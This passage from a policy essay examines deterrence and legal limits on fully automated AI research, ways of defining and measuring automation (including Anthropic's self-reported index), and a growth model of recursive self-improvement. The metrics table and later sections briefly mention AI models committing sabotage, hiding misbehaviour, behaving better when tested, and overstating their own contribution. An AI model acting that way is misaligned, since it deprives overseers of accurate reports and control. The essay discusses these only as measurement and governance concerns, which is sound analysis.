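Hendrycks and Khoja keep their threshold but respond to the objection that it comes too late. If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, they write, the transparency measures built for it could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. These measures include verifying where chips are and inspecting datacentres with the help of AI. Inspectors who can do this could also enforce a limit on computing power, so the two camps want many of the same measures.

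They differ over what to do until it exists. The reply assumes that rivals will accept inspection before their laboratories have models that can automate research, but it is unclear how threats alone could make them accept it. If inspection begins after those models exist, a limit on new training runs will no longer be an early measure. States would have to monitor how all capable models are used, or persuade one another to delete them.

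## The case against a trigger for attack, and for an agreed limit instead

States would still enforce an earlier red line by attacking, and three researchers at the RAND Corporation object to that. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that rivals would not believe threats to sabotage AI projects, and that making such threats could start a war. Mazarr later restated the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and proposed an alternative.

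### Hundreds of targets

The RAND researchers doubt that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. Each would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and the researchers think neither could do that without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the same facilities easy targets, because most laboratories have lax security and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

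The two sides have different aims of attack in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well take hundreds of strikes, but interrupting one laboratory's recursion could take a handful, or a single good cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument here as long as the saboteur knows which laboratory to attack and the work stays in a few places. The work may spread once the laboratory has a finished research model, so RAND's objection is stronger against a threshold at full automation than against an earlier one.

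The RAND researchers also doubt that a threat would change a rival's mind even if the rival believed it. They argue that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. In the earlier example of a government weighing its AI project, going ahead under threat of sabotage was still worth 15. If holding back is worth no more than a failed project, or 0, the government does better to go ahead. Sabotage alone then won't deter it unless failure is certain.

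Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if the rival continues its programme. The rival has to spend money on protecting its datacentres that it could have spent on research, and it reveals its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is true, but it would only slow the race. Their better answer is that a state which respects a red line at full automation keeps most of its programme, so holding back is worth much more than 0. That answer doesn't work for MIRI's red lines, which come earlier and wouldn't let a state keep most of its programme.

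### Acting on ambiguous signs

RAND's most serious objection is that the doctrine would make war more likely. Neither government could easily tell when a rival's AI development had reached the critical moment, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. The leading state would therefore have a reason to hurry, and its rival would have a reason to strike early.

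Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the AI race. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM's escalation ladder and inspections would reduce the danger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also fear that the race could bring confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis within a decade, but they don't expect mutual sabotage to help.

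This reply is partly right, since leaders who have never heard of MAIM could still panic about a rival's recursion. But announcing a threat would not necessarily calm them, and it might frighten leaders who were not yet afraid. Mazarr believes that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a public threat of sabotage would present both governments with a danger they had not been worrying about. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clear, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a government that acted on this prediction too soon could help make it come true.

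The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of total dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the state whose datacentre was sabotaged would probably disagree, and its reaction would determine whether a war followed.

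### Attribution, reliability and the Cold War comparison

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks two strengths of nuclear deterrence, under which a state knows who attacked it and can reliably retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. A state disrupts a project that it considers an imminent threat, so there is no attacker to identify. A developer that expects sabotage also has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be.

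The reply answers the attribution objection when an attack is meant only to do damage, but not when it is also meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a faulty cooling system won't know it has been warned, and one that blames the wrong country might retaliate against a state that did nothing. The reply doesn't do much to answer the reliability objection. Nuclear threats deterred because leaders were fairly sure that the weapons would work, and a preemptive attack has to work too. If MIRI is right that sabotage mostly causes delay, a determined government may decide to accept the delay.

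Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his account, nuclear peace held because both sides kept forces that could survive an attack and hit back, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep order. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two systems differ, and say that MAIM only has to last some years. That defence is fair, but it means they can't use the long nuclear peace as evidence that MAIM would be stable.

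They prefer to compare MAIM with American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer, since it involves a state disrupting a project before it succeeds. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China and the United States both do.

### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese progress. Above all, it would make itself less vulnerable by hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI facilities and by protecting critical infrastructure. He calls this approach Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the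 AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance lets one state dominate the rest. He accepts that "a single, profound threshold" could change this, and fast recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate. He also admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

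Mazarr's plan would work badly alongside MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and they would see "belligerent intentions" in a rival that hardened its datacentres and refused to negotiate. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice for purely defensive reasons while Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, Beijing might conclude that Washington was preparing a bid for dominance. Hidden and scattered datacentres would also make any agreed limit on AI research harder to check.

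If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, any trigger for an attack will be somewhat arbitrary. A legal limit will be too, but mistakes in setting it do much less harm. A government that sets the limit too low loses some useful research and can raise the limit next year, while one that bombs a datacentre too early may start a war. One can therefore accept RAND's case against attacks and still think that states should limit automated research by law or treaty.

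### Human approval as a rule

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists issued in 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval. The rule covers any AI system that creates new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would forbid a recursion. Governments would register large training runs, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the line. The statement calls the rule a red line, but the penalty it proposes is commercial. A country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

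A company could satisfy the rule by having someone approve work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls such approval meaningless. It cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. On a literal reading, the 2024 rule would allow all of this.

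Bodkin and colleagues would enforce human involvement by testing it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change in how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI. If they couldn't explain the work, they would have to stop developing it until they could. After repeated failures, the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. This rule is stricter than the 2024 one, and it would take effect as soon as people stop understanding what they approve, long before full automation.

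### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated research. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", in a passage quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

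The Decoder pointed out that the letter's signatories called only for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. They also named no threshold, so the letter would not require anyone to act once research was fully automated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter was never likely to bind any of the competing companies, because staff at several of them had to be able to sign it.

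In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the request into a policy. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, officials would consider using incentives to move its researchers and chips to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications or making automated research safer. The report gives two example thresholds, one for how fast models improve and another for an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption.

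Crossing a threshold would therefore trigger a discussion, and research might still go much faster than it did in 2026. This flexibility makes sense at home, where the government doesn't yet know how dangerous the research is. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. But an American promise to consider acting would do little to reassure a Chinese official. That would take a firm commitment, which the plan's designers deliberately left out.

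### Caps on computing power and a nine-month delay

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the proposal by Lifland and co-authors from August 2026, is much more definite. It sets out four options for American law:

1. a temporary pause, during which companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers;
2. a division of computing power, with at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable;
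3. a delay, so that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months or so earlier;
4. a cap on risk, under which outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the government holds it below a figure such as 1 per cent a month.

Lifland and his co-authors would choose the second or the third, and move to the fourth if they could make it work. They are confident that strict limits should be in force once AI fully automates software engineering, which they define as the point where a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. People might still be choosing the direction of research then, so this threshold comes before a recursion.

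The delay is a clever rule because it has the most effect when a recursion is fast. If each model could design and train its successor in three months, four generations would take a year. With a nine-month wait before each model could start, they would take four years. But if a generation took two years anyway, the wait would lengthen it by less than 40 per cent. Governments would not have to agree in advance on how fast a recursion would be, and sceptics of a fast one would give up little by accepting the rule. The example assumes that only the newest model does the work. In practice, older models would keep working during the wait, so the rule would slow progress less.

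The fixed division of computing power is less useful because, by the AI Futures Project's own account, it gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is worth least. The cap on risk targets the right thing, but no one has a reliable way to measure risk, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates. Even the 1 per cent figure is alarmingly high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

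Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, would not wait for a threshold before slowing down. In lectures in late 2026, he said that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security and governance they need to be able to slow down when it matters most. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether to start strict limits immediately, but all of them want the government to begin with a mild version so that it learns how to run one.

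### Would a limit hold without a threat of attack?

Within one country, the threat of legal enforcement is probably enough to make AI companies comply with a limit. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Those measures restricted access to finished models, not research inside the companies, but they show that the US government can make AI companies wait.

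The United States could also keep to a limit on its own for a while. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. After that, the limit would have to become international or lapse.

No court can enforce an agreement between states, and Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with numbers. If two states both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. With these payoffs, both states would break an agreement that carried no penalty.

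Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this game but reject it, arguing that racing makes a catastrophe more likely even for the winner, and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, a state that expected its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. It would mainly need evidence that the rival was keeping its word, which inspections and Mazarr's promises could help provide. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American limit because China also wants AI development to be safe.

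Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe this would be enough. They argue that wary governments would reject a voluntary halt without a robust way to "detect and deny violations", and would have little reason to accept inspections without the pressure of deterrence. Others who want an agreement have also proposed using force. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium in 2023, wanted its signatories to be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. The AI Futures Project worries that an international slowdown would leave a large stock of unused computing power, which could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't rule out "carefully crafted deterrence measures".

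States could use milder penalties than an attack. IDAIS would close markets to a country that broke the rules, and the AI Futures Project would let the United States relax its own limit if China sped up. A threat to resume research is easy to believe, because a state that caught its rival cheating would want to resume anyway. Whether the threat deters cheating depends on how far the cheater gets before the other state resumes. Suppose two states stop at the same level and one secretly carries on for three months. At the ordinary pace of research, it gains a three-month lead, which the other can probably survive. If it has started a recursion that runs ten times faster, its lead is equal to two and a half years of ordinary research.

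In the slow case, the agreement can rely on trade penalties and the threat to resume. In the fast case, both would come too late unless inspectors caught the cheating within days or weeks, and the other states would need a quick way to stop the project. That again means sabotage, but the states would be less likely than under MAIM alone to attack over a misunderstanding, because they would have agreed in advance on what counted as a violation. They would still have to be able to reach the datacentres.

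## How full automation could be defined and measured

A rival cannot obey a limit on fully automated research, and inspectors cannot check it, until both governments know what the limit covers. Strategists, companies and scientists have used at least six definitions of full automation. Most of them cover a laboratory that runs without people, but whether the laboratories that existed in 2026 qualify depends on the definition.

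### Six definitions

The strictest definition is that people have no part in the research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "recursion" in this sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement similarly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent (quoted in Lermen, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, 2026). The definition is clear, but a company could evade it by keeping one token employee.

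In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks added a number: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Scale matters because one autonomous researcher would not upset the balance between states. But the number of AI agents is a poor measure of scale, because a company can divide the same work among ten agents or a thousand.

A looser definition is that AI does most of the work. Whether a laboratory meets it depends on what one counts as work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, so they already meet this definition if one counts lines of code. AI's share could be much lower if one counts tasks, working hours or important decisions.

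The fourth definition comes from the scientists' 2024 statement, under which no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This definition depends on who authorises the work, regardless of who does it. But it also requires human assistance, and an employee who signs off on a finished model has approved it but hardly assisted.

The fifth definition is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI, regardless of how the laboratory organises its work. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This definition is closest to what rivals fear, since a fast-moving laboratory is dangerous to them however many people work there. But an observer would have to wait for months after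 the doubling began to be sure it was sustained.

Finally, one could call research effectively automated once people no longer understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would test for this. The team would have to thoroughly understand a system's design and how the code behaves, but would need only a good familiarity with the analysis of the results. Nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field as a whole understands. The team could pool its knowledge, as long as some responsible person understood each important part.

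### Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's index

Several of these definitions require an estimate of how much of the research AI does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho developed a scale for this in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague to help here, since the first task on the list is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". The Epoch researchers instead divided the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 specific tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong. They rated current AI on each task from 0 to 5:

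- 0: people do not use AI for the task;
- 1 (marginal): AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking things up;
- 2 (assists): AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of it and reviews everything;
- 3 (collaborates): AI does large chunks under close human direction;
- 4 (leads): AI does most of the task from a high-level request, under human supervision;
- 5 (autonomous): AI does the task from end to end with "little or no human involvement".

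Level 5 has been worded in two ways, which would cause trouble in a treaty. Under Epoch's text, a task with a little human involvement still qualifies. Press accounts of how Anthropic uses the scale, including Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, describe level 5 as having no human in the loop. A laboratory that kept one supervisor for every thousand agents might be at level 5 under the first wording and level 4 under the second.

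Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion. The list also describes how people do research, and AI systems might make progress by methods unlike the listed tasks. For example, they may never need to write a memo summarising their findings, because they could share them in some other way. A laboratory could then score below 5 on several tasks that its research no longer required.

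Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, comes from an index based on this scale. The company compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Mint also reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and that none had reached level 5. At least 64 per cent was therefore at level 3, where people still give close direction.

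All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic noted in its September post that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. Written records also tend to miss decisions that people make in conversation, which may be the ones that matter most for a recursion. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its main metrics, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Until they report, the trend is more informative than the exact percentage, because a consistent bias in the ratings would not by itself produce such a steep rise.

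### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI describes its progress in terms of jobs. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lermen describes this as a fully automated research system made up of many agents.

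The job titles "intern" and "automated researcher" are easy to understand, but they don't specify how much of the company's research the AI does. They describe what a system can do rather than how it is used, so OpenAI could reach its 2028 target while people still chose every research direction. A rival that treated the announcement of an automated researcher as the start of recursive self-improvement might attack a laboratory where that process had not begun.

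The companies' safety policies have the same limitation. OpenAI's includes a threshold for models that would help its researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind has thresholds for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The companies designed these thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's is far below full automation because it describes helping human researchers rather than replacing them.

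### Fourteen other measurements

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together because each misses something. Some measure how much of the research AI does, and others the pace of progress or how well people oversee the work.

| Metric | What it would count | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does set tasks, such as replicating a paper | Real projects are longer and vaguer, and answers may have leaked into training data |
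| Team trials | Whether AI alone, people alone or mixed teams do best | Results depend on the people and tasks the organisers choose |
| Oversight tests | How often the company's checks catch an AI told to commit sabotage | Whether AI would try it without being told |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive or cheat | Models may behave better when they recognise a test |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | The cause of the fall, and whether the best possible score has risen |
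| Staff surveys | Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | People misjudge this, and forget tasks they no longer do |
| Major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Mental effort, and thinking away from the screen |
| Defects | Share of AI-produced work with errors | Errors that nobody finds |
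| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Attempts that succeed in staying hidden |
| Headcount | Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Customer demand can shift the shares |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Larger training runs raise it without any automation |
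| Permission lists | What AI may do without human review | Informal exceptions and careless approval |

Capital share is a precise measure, but it can rise without any increase in automation. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75 per cent. If it then spends another $6 billion on larger training runs, the share rises to 86 per cent, even though its researchers do the same work as before.

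Headcount is an unreliable measure of automation, since a laboratory may not lay people off as it automates. Chan and colleagues point out that human labour may become more valuable just before full automation, because each researcher directs so much AI work. Headcount could therefore hold steady or even grow until the last human task is automated.

They also warn that most of the metrics register automation only after it has happened, and that the final step may barely change them. If people at a laboratory keep one task out of 60, choosing the direction of research, an unweighted index would put automation at 98 per cent. Handing over that task would start a recursion, but would raise the index only to 100 per cent, a change smaller than many measurement errors. The pace of research might jump if choosing directions had been the bottleneck. It would change far less if other bottlenecks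 remained, a possibility raised in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The permission list is probably the most useful of the 14 for setting a threshold at full automation. Each entry is a yes-or-no question about an action, such as whether an AI system may start a large training run or deploy a model without anyone's approval. A government could include such entries in a red line more easily than an average across 60 tasks. The list's weakness is that rules can differ from practice, since a required approval can be a formality.

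### Anthropic in August 2026

Anthropic has published enough about its research in August 2026 to test the definitions. The table gives two results for the third definition because the result depends on what "most of the work" means.

| Definition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People have no part in the research | No measured area at level 5 | Not crossed |
| Thousands of fully autonomous AI researchers | About 30,000 agents at work at any one time, under human direction | Not crossed |
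| AI writes most of the code | At least 75 per cent of new code | Crossed |
| AI leads most of the research | 26 per cent at level 4 | Not crossed |
| AI improves itself without human approval | People approve the results, but software clears individual actions | Not crossed, if approving results is enough |
| Sustained doubling of pace because of AI | Company has reported none | Not crossed, on the company's account |
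| People no longer understand the work they approve | No independent test | Undecidable |

Anthropic had clearly crossed only one line, which the other leading companies had crossed too, and no government treated that as a reason for an attack. The 30,000 agents exceed the "thousands" in Hendrycks's definition several times over, so whether they meet it depends almost entirely on whether they are fully autonomous.

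The result for human approval is less certain than it looks, because the 2024 statement does not specify whether people must approve each step or only the finished work. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action the agents took and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and referred about 50 cases a week to people, in a month when the agents made more than a billion decisions. People approved the finished work, but software decided whether nearly all the steps towards it could go ahead.

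Anthropic's finding on pace also deserves some caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research. It found that the staff survey behind part of the argument provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also faulted the report for overlooking that research might accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. A company could therefore cross the threshold for pace while still far from the threshold for human involvement.

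As for whether people still understand the work, an Anthropic employee quoted by Bodkin and colleagues describes days when "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", but this is one person's account of bad days. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents working at full capacity would produce about a trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), while 1,000 people could read about 100 million words a day if they read full time, or roughly one part in 10,000. People therefore couldn't read everything, but a good manager understands a project without reading every email. Only something like a comprehension audit would show whether Anthropic's researchers still understand their work.

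These results could change quickly. If Claude led all of the research a year later and people approved every result, AI would be doing most of the work by any count, and the researchers might understand little of it. But because people would still take part in the research and approve it, Anthropic would not have crossed the strictest line or the one in the 2024 statement. A government that feared a recursion would have to decide whether this technicality was reassuring.

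No later reading of Anthropic's index appears to be public. Other evidence from the autumn of 2026 also suggests that full automation had not arrived. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it listed both of its thresholds for automated research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. An October article from Epoch AI on whether AI could automate AI research was subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If that warning is right, that is another reason for people to check an index that an AI model helped to compile.

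### Progress in small steps

Anthropic's figures illustrate the salami-slicing problem that MIRI raises against a threshold at full automation. The share of research that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August, and a president seems very unlikely to order sabotage over an increase of that size.

Gradual change does not rule out a threshold. Speed limits work, although speed varies continuously, because drivers know the limit and the police can measure speed themselves. The figures for automated research, however, come from the companies. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and fear of a foreign attack would give them a much stronger motive. If a government threatened to act once AI led half of a laboratory's research, it should expect the laboratory to report a figure just under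 half.

Hendrycks and Khoja would answer small steps toward full automation with small responses from the escalation ladder. This is better than a single numerical threshold because no state has to decide that one month's progress is intolerable. But the early responses would target research that the deterring state is probably doing too. If the United States had objected in September 2026 to a Chinese laboratory where AI led a quarter of the work, China could have pointed to similar research at Anthropic.

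MIRI's related objection, that general progress can produce research ability without anyone aiming at it, counts mainly against definitions based on capability. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a leading company as saying that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research. A company could therefore cross a red line based on capability without planning to automate its laboratory.

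A company is much less likely to put AI systems in charge of its research by accident than to build systems capable of running it by accident, because someone has to let them start training runs and use computing power. This favours defining full automation by what the systems are allowed to do. A company could still automate its research unintentionally, since managers can extend those permissions one at a time without ever deciding to automate the whole process.

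### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and employees of the leading companies. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were divided on whether red lines would help, and even some supporters saw problems with putting them into practice.

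A forecaster at a nonprofit identified the main difficulty with defining a red line: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Testing possible red lines against Anthropic supports this. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, and Anthropic crossed that line without any obvious catastrophe. People losing their understanding of their own research is much closer to the danger, but nobody can yet say whether that has happened at Anthropic. The permission list is a partial exception, because control over training runs is both fairly concrete and close to what makes a recursion dangerous.

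Other interviewees worried about timing. One said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another thought that AI research might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", which would make fixed limits look silly in hindsight. That risk matters more for a threat between states than for a domestic rule, which a regulator can drop, because rivals may take a government's next threat less seriously if it backs away from a public one. A former researcher at a leading company, however, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and trustworthiness is an advantage between governments that distrust each other.

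Five of the interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, for instance through mandatory reports on how much of their research companies had automated. In deterrence, fixed limits also depend on some transparency. A government needs some idea of how far its rival's automation has gone to enforce a red line, and the reports would give the rival a way to show that it had not crossed the line.

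The interviews are useful for the arguments they contain, but they are weak evidence of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers, ten of them recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. They also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The interviewees were therefore not judging a threat to sabotage another country's datacentres, and might well have had stronger doubts if they had been.

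### Can an ambiguous line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can be imprecise. Laws use words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. States could begin with a vague threat and clarify it through regular talks about how they would respond to particular developments. Ambiguity also answers the worry about salami slicing, because a laboratory that does not know where the limit is cannot stop just below it.

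The legal comparison is weaker than it seems because "reasonable" gets its workable meaning from the thousands of cases in which courts have applied it. A company can ask its lawyers how courts have ruled. Governments would have no such record for automated research and no judge to rule on it. Talks might gradually build a similar record if both sides were willing to discuss what their laboratories were doing.

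Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is the American power grid. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. No cyberattack has taken down the grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that rivals do not want to find out how much damage would bring that response. Other explanations are possible, such as that no rival has yet had a good enough reason to try. Hackers widely believed to work for Russia cut off power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, so the means exist. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to respond with, which fits the deterrence explanation but does not prove it.

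Even if ambiguity protects the grid, the two cases differ in what a rival must give up to avoid retaliation. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by attacking the grid and lose 1,000 if it suffered nuclear retaliation. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the whole gain, and the rival loses nothing by leaving the grid alone. Because it also knows whether it is attacking a power grid, a vague threat is enough to deter it.

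In the earlier example, a government deciding whether to automate its AI research valued the project at 60 if rivals left it alone and 15 if they sabotaged it, and valued holding back at 20. It would hold back only if it put the chance of sabotage above about 89 per cent. A vague red line is unlikely to make it that sure, because it can hope that its own laboratory has not crossed the line.

If a government can keep people in charge of its research and still get most of the benefits of AI, holding back might be worth 50, and a 22 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. This is the strongest reason to think that an ambiguous line could work at full automation, even if it would fail for a broad limit on advanced AI. But a government that does not know where the line is has to stop well short of it. If that reduces the value of holding back to 35, the chance of sabotage must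 exceed 56 per cent to deter the government.

Mistakes are also more dangerous here than with the grid. The United States would retaliate for a blackout that had already happened, while a state enforcing a red line on research would attack before suffering any harm. If the line were vague, that state might attack a laboratory whose managers believed they were complying.

A state could reduce these problems by specifying which research arrangements it will not interfere with and leaving open how it would respond to others. It might, for example, promise not to interfere with any laboratory in which people choose what to train and start every large training run themselves. A rival would then know how to avoid an attack without giving up its AI industry. The rival could still cheat by having an employee start whatever runs the AI systems recommended, so the state would have to limit its promise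 to laboratories where people can explain their choices.

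## How much faster automated research would go, and how large a lead it would give

A limit on fully automated research is worth enforcing only if crossing it would change the balance of power. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a tenfold speed-up would be enough to change it. Whether a laboratory could reach and sustain that pace depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

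### How the loop works

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a laboratory gets out of a given set of chips. If S doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Let R be cumulative research, all the effort put into improving the software so far. In a simple growth model, S = R^r, where r is the return to research, the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. If r is 2, doubling R makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, R has to quadruple for S to double.

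In this model, a higher S does not speed up R while people do the research, because the laboratory still has to hire researchers. Full automation creates a feedback loop, because AI systems then do all the work and the amount of research the laboratory does each month is proportional to S.

To double S, the laboratory has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same multiplication from a larger starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But the laboratory now has twice as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and research accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

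Suppose the first doubling takes two months. Lermen cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, so a two-month doubling assumes an immediate fourfold speed-up.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 11 per cent shorter | 35 per cent longer |
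| Length of the tenth doubling | 3 weeks | 29 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 12.6 months | 107 months |
| Gain in efficiency after six months | 11-fold | 5-fold |
| Gain in efficiency after a year | 590-fold | 14-fold |

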